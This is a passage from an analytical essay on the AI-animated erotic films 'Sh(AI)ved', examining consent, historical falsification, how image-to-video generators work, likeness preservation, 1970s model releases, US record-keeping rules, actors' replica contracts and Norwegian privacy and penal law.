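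"Sh(AI)ved" does not meet the conditions of the puzzle, because Cultpix shows the films to paying subscribers around the world. The makers therefore cannot defend them as a harmless fantasy. On Öhman's approach, the question is whether the films belong to the wider practice, so the models' earlier nudity hardly matters, and perhaps their consent doesn't either. By comparing the films to Grok, the critics imply that they do belong to it. The films fit that practice imperfectly, since they come from published erotica and the still that Cultpix posted shows men as well as women. Benn objects that arguments of this type, even when sound, do not explain why the woman in the picture has a complaint of her own. Yet the critics on X and Bluesky were complaining on behalf of the people pictured.

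### A false record of 1976

One objection would remain even if every model had signed a release last year. The films look as if they were shot in 1976, but they record almost nothing that happened then. IBTimes UK wrote that the makers had used AI to fabricate "movement and cinematic continuity" from scenes that nobody had filmed. Later viewers could mistake the gestures, voices and manners for those of the period.

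How serious this is depends on what source material the makers had. In 2018 a speech-synthesis company produced a recording of John F. Kennedy giving the speech he was due to deliver in Dallas on the day of his assassination, an example de Ruiter also discusses. The voice was artificial, but the words came from the planned speech. Unless Meier took the films' dialogue from text in the magazine, a person or an AI program invented it.

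However, people have faked photographs for almost as long as they have taken them. Benn mentions prints from the 1850s that combined several negatives into one picture. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* presents the argument that deepfakes merely return viewers to a scepticism about images that was always warranted. This is a fair answer to the worry that a few erotic shorts will ruin the historical record, but it helps less when a viewer has no way to check a particular clip.

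Labelling is the usual remedy, and the makers did it fairly well by announcing the use of AI and putting it in the title. De Ruiter points out that deception has to succeed to count as deception, and a subscriber who knows how Meier made the films has not been deceived.

Labels get lost when someone cuts a clip from a film and posts it without the title, and a VHS tape with retro packaging may turn up in a box of real ones in twenty years. 404 Media observed that the early deepfakes of film stars seldom fooled anyone, since nobody expected a famous actress to have made hardcore pornography. But a woman who posed for an erotic magazine in 1976 could easily have made an erotic film as well, so a stranger who came across the clip would have no particular reason to doubt it.

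A permanent label on every frame would deal with most of that, but it would not answer the objection about consent. Benn's argument does not depend on anyone believing the image is real, and de Ruiter treats the depicted person's objection as separate from the deception of viewers. A woman who does not want to appear in a sexual film, speaking lines she never spoke, can object just as much when the film is labelled as computer-made.

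## How much of the films was in the photographs

Each photograph records a single instant, so whatever happens in a film after that instant came from another source. Cultpix's phrase "We added motion and sound" makes the AI's share of the films sound small.

No report names the tools Multiformat used, so the best available guide is published research on comparable systems. However, Multiformat may have combined several tools or edited the results by hand.

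### How a still becomes a clip

Wan, an openly available video generator from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a useful example because *Wan* (2025) describes its design in detail. A colour picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels contains about 2.8 million numbers, three for each pixel. A program called an encoder compresses these to about 230,000 numbers, which preserve the picture's layout and appearance but take much less computing to process. The encoder compresses each frame of a video the same way and, after the first frame, also combines every four frames into one set of numbers.

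The generator learns from millions of videos with written descriptions. In training, the developers take a compressed real video, x₁, and a set of random numbers of the same size, x₀, which engineers call noise. They blend the two:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀

Here t is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the proportions, and xₜ is the blend. At t = 0 it is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean video. The direction from the noise to the video is

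v = x₁ − x₀

The model, written u, receives the blend, the value of t and the conditions c, which are the text and, for image-to-video generation, the still. Its task is to predict v. Training adjusts the model's internal settings, θ, to make this error as small as possible:

error = average of ‖u(xₜ, c, t; θ) − v‖²

The double bars stand for the overall size of the difference between the prediction and the right answer. Suppose one number in the real video is 0.8 and the matching noise is −0.4. At t = 0.25 the blend is −0.1, and the model should predict 1.2.

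When someone uses the finished model, the program starts from fresh noise, with no real video to recover. At each step, the model predicts a direction and the program moves all the numbers slightly that way, until t reaches 1. In the simplest version, a step of size Δ adds Δ·u(xₜ, c, t; θ) to xₜ. *NovaFlow* (2025), a robotics study that used Wan, took 40 steps for each clip. A decoder then turns the finished numbers into frames.

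Wan treats the photograph as the first frame and leaves the rest of the clip blank. It also supplies a mask, a list in which 1 marks a frame to preserve and 0 marks a frame to generate. For a clip of 81 frames, a typical length in Wan's training, the mask has one 1 and eighty 0s.

Wan's developers also filtered the training videos for this task, keeping those in which the first frame resembled the rest. This makes the model more likely to produce clips that stay close to the photograph, which supports Cultpix on appearance, but it gives the model no information about how a particular woman moved in 1976.

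### Many possible clips from one photograph

The program starts from random noise, so the same photograph and instruction can produce different clips. The model has learned a probability distribution, P(V | C), which is how likely each video V is given the conditions C, and each clip is one sample from it.

Tedla, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generating the Past, Present and Future from a Motion-Blurred Image*, tested this with blurred photographs, which contain more evidence of movement than a sharp magazine picture does. They generated four clips from one blurred photograph of a face, and the head moved from left to right in some and from right to left in others. A blurred taxi drove forwards in all four of its clips, as taxis usually do. They concluded that the model "does not exactly recover the motion that occurred" but generates plausible versions of it.

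They also measured how quickly the model's accuracy drops outside the period a picture captures. They averaged seven frames of real video, shot at 240 frames a second, into one blurred picture, then had the model generate those seven frames, the three before and the three after. The model was about equally accurate on all seven but less accurate on the frames before and after, although the blur still helped it generate them. Three frames at that speed last an eightieth of a second, and a five-second clip lasts 400 times as long.

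Sharp photographs also leave the choice of movement open, though they rule out some movements. *Motion Modes* (Pandey, Gadelha and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to produce up to six distinct movements of one object from a single still. In one example, a drawer could plausibly open or close but could not move upwards.

A woman photographed with her hand raised might be about to wave, fix her hair or shield her eyes. She contributed the pose, but the movement that follows in an AI clip depends on random noise, patterns the model learned from videos of other people, and any text instruction. The person making the film also chooses the movement by keeping one clip and discarding others.

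### An illustrative count

Nobody has published the length of the films or the number of source photographs, so this calculation is only illustrative. Suppose a filmmaker turns each of ten photographs into one five-second clip at 24 frames a second:

10 photographs × 5 seconds × 24 frames = 1,200 frames

At most ten of those frames correspond to photographs. The other 1,190, or about 99%, are invented. Even the ten may not be exact copies, because encoding and decoding can alter small details. The proportion of invented frames is higher in longer clips. *NovaFlow* also used Google's Veo 3 to make eight-second clips at 24 frames a second, or 192 frames from each picture.

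The count measures how many moments the camera recorded, but it exaggerates how much of the picture is new, because an invented frame may still show the same face, sofa and wallpaper as the photograph. The 119 invented frames in a clip may add very little if the people hardly move, but they contain all of the action if the people turn round, embrace or talk.

A magazine spread often has several pictures from one shoot. Wan can also generate the movement between two pictures, using one as the first frame and the other as the last. With ten pictures in sequence, Meier could have made nine clips that each began and ended with a real photograph, which would tie the films more closely to the shoot. But the photographer may have taken the pictures minutes apart and rearranged the models in between, so a smooth movement from one pose to the next might never have happened. There is no report on whether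 Meier worked this way.

### Voices and lips

The photographs have no sound, so the script and voices for the films' dialogue and voice-over had to come from elsewhere.

One method is to generate the voice first. *Avatar V* (2026), a technical report from the AI video company HeyGen, describes a system in which a user supplies a script and a recording of someone speaking, which can be as short as ten seconds. The program extracts a numerical description of the voice, including its tone, rhythm and accent, and a language model generates new speech in that voice. The video model then takes the speech as an input, along with the picture and the text, and matches the mouth to each sound.

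The other way is to generate picture and sound together from a written description. *MM-Sonate* (2026) describes speech as especially hard for such systems because the lips have to match the sound closely.

Independent AI filmmakers often use a separate voice tool. The programme for the Center for Digital Narrative's *An Eye for AI Cinema*, an exhibition in Bergen in October 2025, lists the software behind each work. At least five combined video generators with the voice service ElevenLabs. The programme does not mention Multiformat, so it only shows what was common practice at the time.

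Copying a model's voice would require a recording of her, and nobody has reported that the makers had one. The voices in the films most likely come from actors, are cloned from other people, or are synthetic voices that don't copy anyone in particular. Makers can add a voice-over without changing the picture, since the narrator may be off screen, but for dialogue they also have to change the speaker's mouth.

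Lip movements that match the words are not evidence that anyone spoke them. HeyGen scored clips with SyncNet, a program that measures how well lips match sound. Avatar V's clips scored 8.97 and real recordings scored 7.93, so by this measure the lips matched the sound better in the artificial clips.

### From restoration to invention

IBTimes UK placed the films somewhere between animation, restoration and digital fabrication. These methods differ in how much the original material determines the result.

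| Method | What the original provides | What someone has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The whole picture | Almost nothing |
| Repair | The picture around the damage | Small missing details |
| Colouring | Shapes, light and shade | The colours |
| Filling in between real frames | Positions just before and just after | The positions between them |
| Animating one still | One position | All the movement, and anything the camera could not see |
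| Inventing speech | No words | The words, the voice and the matching lips |

Peter Jackson's documentary "They Shall Not Grow Old" (2018) used most of the methods in the table. Its source was the Imperial War Museum's silent footage of British soldiers in the First World War. Stereo D's colour supervisor told TVBEurope that the company first removed flicker, grain and scratches, and then raised the frame rate. The hand-cranked cameras had recorded 10 to 18 frames a second, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), and the finished film runs at 24.

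That meant inventing at least 14 of every 24 frames where the camera had run at 10 frames a second, and at least six where it had run at 18. But no gap between real frames was longer than about a tenth of a second, and a soldier's arm can't do much in that time that the frames on either side wouldn't show. Pornhub's "Remastured" also added frames between real ones. An animated still has only one real frame, so no later frame constrains the movement invented for the rest of the clip.

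Jackson's treatment of speech is the closest comparison with the dialogue in "Sh(AI)ved". KCRW's *Peter Jackson on ‘They Shall Not Grow Old’* recounts that his team hired forensic lip readers to work out what the soldiers were saying, and that actors performed the lines. One soldier was saying "We're in pictures!", according to AARP. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) reported in its review that, for a scene of an officer addressing his troops, the researchers identified the regiment from its insignia and found the actual speech in the museum's papers.

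Some of this was still guesswork. Lip reading does not reveal a man's accent or tone of voice, and historians have questioned the soundtrack for that reason. But the footage gave Jackson's team evidence of what the men said, which they could read correctly or incorrectly. A lip reader can't work out a sentence from a single photograph, even if the person's mouth is open.

"Sh(AI)ved" therefore belongs in the last two rows of the table, much further from restoration than "We added motion and sound" suggests. The makers and their software had to supply all the motion and sound, which in a film include nearly everything a person does. They may also have added colour, which the coverage lists among the films' features, but no report specifies whether the magazine printed the pictures in black and white.

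### Does the person stay recognisable?

A model who posed for the photographs would have less reason to say that a film shows her if her face changed into someone else's. Researchers usually test for this with face-recognition software such as ArcFace, which converts each face into a list of numbers, and compare two lists by cosine similarity. A score of 1 means that the numbers in both lists are in the same proportions, and a score near 0 means that the faces have little in common.

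Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, ran such a test on image-to-video models. They used 600 scenes with small faces, which are hard because the model has few pixels to work from. They generated a clip from each still and compared the faces in the clip with the face in the still. The average similarity was 0.38 for a smaller version of Wan 2.2, 0.48 for a model from Alibaba, the researchers' company, and 0.58 for a larger version of Wan 2.2. The researchers explain that small errors build up from frame to frame, and the face can drift towards an "average face".

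They then trained the models further, rewarding them for keeping the face the same. The scores rose to 0.55, 0.70 and 0.69. In a separate comparison using 50 of the images, 96 volunteers judged that the retrained models preserved identity better.

The retraining also revealed a conflict between likeness and movement. When the researchers removed a safeguard that kept the larger Wan model close to its original behaviour, similarity rose further, to 0.75, but 58% of the clips had unnaturally rigid faces, compared with 7% before retraining and 10% after retraining with all the safeguards in place. Another AI model judged which faces were rigid, so these percentages are approximate. A likeness is evidently easiest to preserve when the face stays still, but a film with dialogue needs faces that move.

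Newer systems did much better on larger, talking faces. HeyGen tested five systems, including its own, on talking people from online videos. Each system received the first frame of a real clip and, if it could use one, the soundtrack. On the 36 cases that all five could complete, average similarity to a reference picture ranged from 0.71 for Google's Veo 3.1 to 0.84 for HeyGen's Avatar V. The real footage scored only 0.86, because a person's face looks different from one moment to the next. HeyGen had an interest in the result, and Avatar V had the advantage of a reference video of each person. But Kling O3 Pro, a competitor's product, scored almost as high, also 0.84 when rounded.

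*Beyond Copy-Paste* (2026) found similar scores, from 0.76 to 0.88, for seven other models on 50 clips of talking faces. Those models received three reference pictures of each person, so their task was easier than animating a single photograph.

Human raters do not always agree with the software. HeyGen's raters gave Kling O3 Pro the lowest mark for identity, 4.18 out of 5, although the software had ranked it second. They gave OmniHuman 1.5 a mark of 4.70, although its similarity score was only 0.73. *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) also warns that an average can hide failures, because it does not show how reliably each result keeps the person's identity. A model that usually preserves a face may still make one woman in a collection look like someone else.

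The likenesses in "Sh(AI)ved" probably survived better in some pictures than in others. Full-length photographs have small faces, and *ARGUS* (2026) lists small faces, sharply turned heads and hidden features among the conditions that make identity hard to preserve. The four people in the still that Cultpix posted are all looking down. If a model animated such a picture and made one of them look up, it would have to invent part of the face. In a close-up, a good 2026 system could probably keep a woman recognisable while she talked.

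Nobody has run any of these tests on the films. Anyone with the magazine and a subscription could compare the faces, but a former model or someone who knew her in 1976 would be a better judge. *ARGUS* used public figures in its tests because people are more sensitive to changes in a face they know.

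## What a model agreed to in 1976 and what an agreement says now

Cultpix says the models were paid and consented. This is easy to believe for the photographs, since magazines did pay their models and nobody has suggested that the photographer worked in secret. Whether the models also agreed to anything like the films depends on what they signed, if anything. The magazine's country is unknown, so both Scandinavian and American practice are relevant.

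### Magazine work in the 1970s

Denmark and Sweden had legalised pornography by 1976, but Norway still banned it (Svanberg, 2023, *The Legalisation of Child Pornography in Sweden and What Followed (1969-1999)*). If the source photographs were explicit, the magazine is therefore unlikely to have been published openly in Norway, Multiformat's own country. Svanberg's article is mainly about child pornography, but no report suggests that anyone in the 1976 photographs was under age.

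Legalisation produced surprisingly little information about the models. Svanberg cites the historian Klara Arnberg's finding that until the mid-1990s the Swedish debate was mainly about the effects of pornography on its consumers and on third parties, not about the people in it. Arnberg also found that the Swedish trade was well advanced before 1971. Publishers had therefore formed their habits while they were breaking the law or coming close to it, so they had little reason to keep signed agreements.

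The magazine *Private*, which Berth Milton founded in Stockholm in 1965, gives some idea of those habits. Milton took many of the pictures himself. He sold the magazine by mail order and through informal deals with tobacconists and sailors, and his bookkeeping was partly formal and partly informal, as was typical of the business. He may have had his models sign something, but a detailed contract with each of them would have been out of character.

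The women in *Private* appeared under invented first names. They received a modelling fee but no copyright in the pictures, and they very probably got nothing when the company put its back issues online for paying members in 2015. This also happened outside pornography. The Swedish actress Harriet Andersson joked that she had never made any money from the widely reproduced still of her in "Summer with Monika" (1953). But the picture helped make her famous, whereas an anonymous magazine model got only the fee.

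American practice varied widely. At the cheap end, All American Studios in Alhambra, California, sold magazines, photo sets and slides by independent photographers in the early 1970s, reputedly without paying them, according to the Online Archive of California's *Finding aid to the erotic and physique studios photography collection*. The finding aid lists nearly all the studio's models by first name alone. A publisher that never paid a photographer may never have acquired the photographer's rights, and a company that bought the pictures from that publisher decades later would have the same problem.

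At the expensive end of the market, Playboy Press financed shoots with models from a leading agency, and the photographer had a release signed before he started work. One of those shoots led to a lawsuit, which made the wording of the release public.

### Shields v. Gross

Simons (1983) wrote the majority opinion in *Shields v. Gross* for the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court. In 1975, the photographer Garry Gross hired the actress Brooke Shields, then a ten-year-old model, through the Ford Model Agency for several jobs, including nude photographs for a Playboy Press book. Her mother and legal guardian, Teri Shields, signed two consents beforehand. The fee was $450.

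Besides the book, the pictures appeared in other publications and, at larger than life size, in a shop window on Fifth Avenue. Shields and her mother knew about these uses. Shields later put the photographs in a book about herself, for which her mother had to get Gross's authorisation. In 1980 she learned that the French magazine *Photo* had printed several of them and that Gross planned to publish them further. She tried to buy the negatives, and in 1981 she sued for damages and an order to stop any further use.

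The trial judge found that the consents set no limits on time or use and dismissed her claim. Gross agreed to an order that kept the pictures out of pornographic magazines and other publications whose appeal was mainly prurient. An appeal court then barred him from using them for advertising or trade as well, but its judges gave different reasons. Two thought that a child could cancel a consent her parent had given. A third agreed and added that the consents could have expired after three years. A fourth considered the consents too unfair to be valid.

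In 1983 the Court of Appeals lifted that wider ban by four votes to three. Simons wrote that New York's judges had never recognised a general right to privacy, but the legislature had created a narrower right by statute. The statute let people sue a business that used their picture for advertising or trade without written consent, which for a minor had to come from a parent or guardian. Children can normally cancel contracts, but Simons held that the legislature had made this kind binding by specifying who had to sign. He also thought the industry needed certainty. New York had a procedure for a court to approve a child actor's contract in advance, but he considered it impractical for a model who went from one session to the next for modest fees. He added that a parent who wanted limits could write them into the consent.

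Judge Jasen, writing for the three dissenters, stressed that Shields, by then 17, wanted to stop only future uses. He pointed out that other statutes removing a minor's right to cancel did so expressly, and for contracts that plainly benefited the minor, such as student loans. The privacy statute did not mention the right. Jasen considered a parent's consent an additional protection, which the majority had used to remove an older one, the right to cancel. He saw no reason for a child to bear "the burden imposed by her mother's bad judgment" for the rest of her life.

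The dissent would not help an adult who posed in 1976, because it rests entirely on the special position of children. The majority's decision is more useful to Cultpix. If a broad release could bind Shields, who was ten at the time and did not sign it herself, a court applying the same law would be unlikely to release an adult from one because she had come to dislike the pictures. Shields had a similar complaint, since she was embarrassed because the photographs "are not me now".

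But Shields was trying to stop Gross from republishing the photographs he had taken, so the judges did not have to decide what he could do with altered versions. They also left in place an order, to which Gross had agreed, that kept the photographs out of pornographic publications, so the case offers only limited support to a company releasing erotic films. And the judges applied a New York statute, which may not cover a shoot in Copenhagen or Stockholm.

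### What the 1975 wording would permit

The release that Simons reproduces looks like a standard form, because it refers to pictures "of me" although a mother was signing for her daughter. It allowed the photographer, his "assigns" (people to whom he transferred his rights) and anyone acting with his permission to publish and republish the pictures "for any purpose whatsoever", in colour or in black and white. They could use a fictitious name, add printed matter and use pictures in which the model was "distorted in character, or form". She gave up the right to inspect the result.

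A form like this would put Cultpix in a much stronger position than its posts on X did. One critic objected that the models did not "consent to you", and the clause on assigns would answer that objection if Multiformat could trace its permission back to the photographer. The form also allows reproduction in colour, and its clause on distortion would probably cover a computer-altered still photograph, even if the model disliked the result.

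Movement and speech are harder to fit within the form's terms. The form covers "photographic pictures or portraits" and reproductions of them, and the only words it mentions are printed ones. A lawyer for Cultpix could argue that a film is just a long series of pictures, and that "any purpose whatsoever" excludes no use. A lawyer for one of the models could reply that the phrase covers only uses of her photographs, and that a scene she never acted is not one of them. The model's lawyer has the better argument, at least about the dialogue. Simons himself wrote that a defendant's protection is "no broader than the consent executed to him".

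The New York photographer's form shows that very broad releases existed at the time, so the critics cannot assume that the models' paperwork, if there was any, covered only a single issue. But one form can't show what other photographers used, let alone what a Scandinavian magazine used.

It also shows how widely pictures can be used under a release like that. Gross later licensed a company called Art Trends to make and sell art prints of the photographs. Shields, still 17, asked a federal judge, Leval, to stop the sales, this time relying on a constitutional right to privacy.

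### Old grants and new technology

Courts have often decided whether an old contract covers a technology that came later. Many of these disputes in the United States were over home video, and the results depended heavily on the contract's wording.

In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988), a licence allowed the makers of "Medium Cool" (1969) to use a song in the film and to show the film in cinemas and on television. A federal appeals court held that the licence did not cover selling the film on videocassette. In *Platinum Record Co. v. Lucasfilm* (1983), by contrast, a 1973 agreement let Lucasfilm use old pop recordings in "American Graffiti" and exploit the film by any means "now or hereafter known". The court held that this plainly covered cassettes and discs, and that the contract did not have to list every possible use.

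A clause about future media can therefore apply even to media that neither side foresaw. The Shields form has no such clause, although its references to "any media" and "any purpose" come fairly close. If the 1976 models signed a release that covered every medium then known or later invented, Cultpix could use it to defend streaming the photographs.

It would be less useful for defending the films. The clause settled how a finished work could reach its audience, and someone who bought "American Graffiti" on cassette saw the same film, with the same songs, as people had seen in the cinema. "Sh(AI)ved" is a new work that did not exist in any medium in 1976, so the line about distortion in the Shields form is more relevant to it than any clause about media.

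Both video cases also concerned music, which its owners license for a living. A judge might well read a grant of rights more cautiously when it covers a person's own body and voice in a sexual film.

### The records a careful maker would need

Before animating a photograph like these, a careful maker would want to know each person's legal name, their age on the day of the shoot and what they had signed. The maker would also need evidence matching each name to the right face, and documents showing that the rights passed from the photographer or publisher to the present owner, and then to Multiformat. If the release was missing, or did not clearly cover a film with dialogue, the maker would have to find the model and ask her.

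Proof of age belongs on the list even when everyone in the pictures looks like an adult. Swedish law set no age limit for people in printed pornography until 1980, so it gave publishers little reason to check. Captions are not reliable proof of age either. When *Private* put its old issues online, it changed or removed some of the ages beside the pictures, because the original captions had given ages under 18 and would now be illegal. None of the women looks under age, but it might be impossible to find out how old they were.

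The United States now requires producers to keep such records, but only for some kinds of material. The U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2257* applies to anyone who produces images of actual sexually explicit conduct for sale across state or national borders. The producer must examine an identity document for every performer, record the performer's name, date of birth and any other names used, and keep the records available for inspection. Every copy must carry a notice of where the records are kept. A first offence can bring up to five years in prison. Congress passed the law in 1988, so no American publisher had this duty in 1976.

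It is less clear whether the rule reaches a film made today from an old photograph. The statute includes a "computer-manipulated image of an actual human being". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 75.1 Definitions*, a person who creates such an image counts as a primary producer, like a photographer, and the production date is the day they created it. On that reading, an AI film from 2026 is a new production. A website that puts the film online can be a producer too.

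However, section 2257 covers only conduct that really took place. If a computer turns a photograph of two people embracing into a sex scene, no actual sex took place. Its companion, *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 2257A*, extends similar duties to simulated conduct, which the regulations define as conduct by performers that a reasonable viewer would take for real sex. A convincing AI film fits that definition quite well, except that the definition seems written for performers who did the simulating themselves.

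The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 75.7* (2008) lets a producer label a work as exempt from the rules if it contains only actual conduct from before July 1995, or simulated conduct from before 18 March 2009. A plain reissue of the 1976 magazine would qualify. Section 2257A also exempts anything produced "in whole or in part" before it took effect, so the makers of an animated version could argue that the photographer produced part of the film in 1976. The text supports that argument, but it also supports the answer the government could give, that a manipulated image dates from when it was manipulated.

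None of this applies if the films contain only nudity and suggestion. The rules do not count simple nudity as sexually explicit conduct, and their definition of simulated conduct excludes sex that a film only suggests. The coverage does not describe the films in enough detail to tell whether they go further.

Even a perfect set of these records would not prove Cultpix's claim about consent. The American rule exists to keep minors out of pornography, so a producer can comply fully and still have no evidence that a woman agreed to the film.

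### Contracts written for digital replicas

Some performers now have agreements that deal directly with computer-made performances. The best known are the contracts of SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors. Its 2023 contract with the studios already covered replicas that a producer makes from existing material without the performer taking part, which is very close to what Multiformat did with the photographs. The contract generally required the performer's consent to the particular use.

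The union's members ratified a new four-year contract in 2026, with 91.4% in favour, and Screen Daily listed stronger protection over AI and digital replicas among its terms. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* describes new restrictions on how producers may use replicas, and rules for "synthetic performers", which are made entirely with AI and do not copy any particular person. A producer who wants to use a synthetic performer in a human role must show that it would bring "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* adds that this value is judged against both a union performer in person and a digital replica of one. The people in "Sh(AI)ved" would count as replicas under these definitions because they copy the likenesses of particular men and women.

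Pay has also changed. Under the union's 2025 contracts for commercials, an advertiser who uses a performer's replica must pay what the performer would have earned for working in person, including fees for continued use, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). A model paid a one-off fee in 1976 was not entitled to more when her picture was reused.

California has gone further and made some vague replica clauses unenforceable. The law is known as AB 2602 and has been in force since 1 January 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *State laws regulating AI in entertainment industry* (2025) explains that California and New York took up ideas from the actors' contracts and applied them to performances of all kinds. The text, in the California Labor Code's *Labor Code section 927*, strikes out a clause only if three things are true of it:

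- The clause allows a replica to do work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
- It lacks a "reasonably specific description" of how the replica will be used.
- The person had neither a lawyer who negotiated the replica rights, with the terms set out clearly in a signed document, nor a union whose contract deals with replicas.

As an exception to the second condition, a clause without a specific description can still stand if the uses are consistent with the contract and with the "fundamental character" of the original photography or soundtrack.

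Suppose a 1976 model had signed the Shields form and California law applied, which is unlikely for a Scandinavian shoot. AB 2602 could still cover a contract that old, because only the replica's performance has to date from 2025 or later. The phrase "any purpose whatsoever" is the opposite of a specific description. The exception would not obviously save the clause, because a film in which people move and talk differs in character from a set of stills. A magazine model also probably had no lawyer or union. The makers' best argument would be that the first condition was not met, since a woman of seventy would not have been hired to play herself at twenty and the replica therefore replaced none of her work. AB 2602 is meant to protect working performers whose employers might replace them, so it fits a retired model badly.

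Section 927 also excludes authorised remastering from its definition of a replica, but includes a realistic likeness of someone who never gave the performance, or whose real performance has changed in its fundamental character. Cultpix says "We added motion and sound", which fits the definition of a replica.

The table compares the Shields form with American terms from 2025 and 2026.

| | The 1975 release in *Shields v. Gross* | Present-day American terms |
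|---|---|---|
| Use | Any purpose, including distorted pictures | In California, a replica clause needs a reasonably specific description of its uses, unless a lawyer or union represented the performer or the use fits the original work |
| Duration | No limit | Section 927 sets no limit, so the parties have to agree one |
| Pay | A $450 fee | In union commercials, the same as for work in person |
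| Withdrawal | None in the wording, and the court refused it | None in section 927, so it depends on the contract |
| Heirs | No mention in the published wording | California restricts replicas of dead personalities |

The last entry in the table comes from a companion bill to AB 2602. The companion bill widened the state's existing restrictions, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Newer terms are not better in every respect, since a performer who signs a clear and specific replica clause today may find it as hard to get out of as Shields found the agreement in her case.

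The union contracts cover actors in films, television and commercials, so someone who poses for an erotic magazine now would depend on the publisher's own terms and local law. The adult industry has become very concerned about AI copies, mainly because of piracy. XBIZ's *Porn Piracy* (2026), a trade press article, describes outsiders who clone performers' voices and make new scenes with their faces, and treats this as the theft of a person's identity. Multiformat also made new scenes from existing pictures of real people, and would differ from the pirates only if it had permission.

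Under Lustery's contract clause on AI, a performer can agree to be filmed, be paid and see the film go on sale without agreeing to an AI version of it.

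## Whether the law forbids such films

No police force, regulator or court is reported to have examined "Sh(AI)ved". The countries involved have quite different rules. A living model who never agreed to the films would probably have her strongest criminal complaint in France, which has a specific offence for sexual deepfakes. She would also have a good civil claim in Norway if she has ever lived there. American federal law would help her least, because it makes an exception for what a person has already exposed in a public or commercial setting.

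These answers assume that someone could recognise her and that the films are sexual enough for each law, neither of which the coverage settles.

### Copyright in the photographs

Norwegian copyright in the pictures had probably not expired when the films came out. Riksantikvaren (2024), Norway's directorate for cultural heritage, says that an ordinary photograph is protected for 15 years after the year of the photographer's death, and for at least 50 years. A picture taken in 1976 is therefore protected until at least the end of 2026, even if the photographer died long ago. Photographs original enough to count as artistic works are protected for longer.

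Multiformat would therefore have needed permission from the photographer or whoever now owns the rights. Fotografforbundet, the Norwegian photographers' association, tells picture buyers that they may not use AI on a photograph without the photographer's explicit consent. Its members stand to benefit from that rule, but a licence to reprint a picture does not obviously include turning it into a film.

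Even a valid copyright licence would not mean that the model had consented. Copyright belongs to the photographer, who can sell it. The model has a separate right over the use of her likeness, and the photographer can pass on only the permission she gave him.

Gulating lagmannsrett's *Fotomodellsaken* (2010), a Norwegian appeal case, arose from this kind of split. A silversmith's firm had paid 50,000 kroner towards a photographer's book and had a written agreement with him about the pictures. In 2008 the models' side found one of the pictures in a magazine advertisement for a belt, and the models took the firm to court despite its agreement with the photographer.

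When the copyright runs out, the photographer's heirs can no longer object to copying. A model protected by Norwegian law still can.

### Norway

Section 104 of the Norwegian Copyright Act gives people a right to their own image. The text parliament passed in 2018 (Stortinget, *Lovvedtak 53*) forbids anyone to reproduce or publicly show a photograph of a person without their consent. The right lasts for the person's lifetime and 15 years after the year of death. The section does not require written consent, so a spoken agreement from 1976 could count if someone could prove it.

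One of the five exceptions is for pictures of current and general interest. Gramfors might argue that changing attitudes to nudity are of such interest, but the picture itself must be, and a 1976 photograph of an unnamed model hardly is. The other exceptions, which include crowd scenes and a photographer's own advertising, do not seem to fit.

A bigger obstacle is that section 104 protects only people who live or have lived in Norway. The magazine was probably published abroad, and many of its models may never have lived in Norway.

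It is also uncertain whether an AI film counts as a photograph. According to *Lovregulering av deepfakes* (2024), a memorandum from the parliament's research section (Stortingets utredningsseksjon), a photograph under section 104 is a picture made with light or other radiation, including film. Pictures made purely by electronic means, such as computer drawings, are not covered. The researchers thought that a photograph remains protected when someone alters it directly. They were less sure about a new picture that software constructs from information in a series of photographs, because light did not directly produce it. However, the section also covers copies, and such a picture is arguably not purely electronic if the software started from photographs.

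"Sh(AI)ved" seems to fall between these two cases. If Meier used a generator like Wan, only the opening frame of each clip is close to a copy of the magazine picture. That frame alone should be enough to require the model's consent. The later frames seem closer to an altered photograph, since her face and body still come from one particular picture of her.

The uncertainty matters more in a criminal case. Breaching section 104 is a crime, and Norwegian courts do not convict unless the wording of a law clearly covers what the accused did. In 2012 the Supreme Court heard the case of a blogger who had urged people to kill police officers. The law at the time punished such appeals in printed matter, but the majority held that it did not cover a blog, although they thought the conduct clearly deserved punishment. A court might be similarly cautious about calling generated frames photographs.

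#### The Norwegian Penal Code

Section 267 a of the Penal Code applies to anyone who wrongfully makes available to another person a picture, film or sound recording of a degrading or obviously private kind, such as one showing someone's sex life or intimate body parts. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or six months for gross negligence. Sharing degrading pictures without consent was already illegal under more general sections, but a committee of Stortinget noted that those sections did not expressly mention it.

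Making a film is not an offence under section 267 a, but showing it to one other person can be. Multiformat could therefore have committed the offence by delivering the films to Cultpix, before any subscriber saw them.

Cultpix could reply that pictures sold in a magazine are not "obviously private", and that the models consented. A prosecutor could answer that the magazine published only the poses, and that inventing a sex life for someone is degrading whether or not she has posed nude. Under the rule on gross negligence, a company that animated erotic photographs without looking for the releases might be liable even if it sincerely believed that the models had agreed.

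However, the legislative history of section 267 a limits "picture" and "film" to photographic material and excludes animation, though manipulated pictures can qualify. In 2024 the justice ministry apparently thought the section covered deepfakes, while the law professor Olav Torvund thought it did not cover fictitious pictures. The research section left the question open, and by April that year had found no published conviction for a deepfake.

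Section 267, on violating privacy through a public communication, does not depend on how the film was made. A communication is public if it can reach more than 20 or 30 people, which a streaming service easily does. Prosecutors use both sections, as a Supreme Court decision shows (Høyesterett, 2026). That case concerned a person whom police arrested in May 2026 over videos on social media. The videos included real recordings of child-welfare staff, so the case does not settle how the sections apply to invented scenes. Section 266, on reckless conduct, fits less well because the offender must intend the victim to notice, and the makers may have assumed that the models would never see the films.

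The government has so far relied on existing laws. In Stortinget's *Dokument 15:8* (2026), a collection of written answers to members of parliament, the digitalisation minister Karianne Tung responded to a question about Grok by saying that using AI does not make an illegal act legal. Later that month, in Stortinget's *Dokument 15:9* (2026), the culture minister Lubna Jaffery called the Copyright Act technology-neutral and declined to appoint a committee on generative AI, but neither answer settles what counts as a photograph.

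#### Models who never lived in Norway

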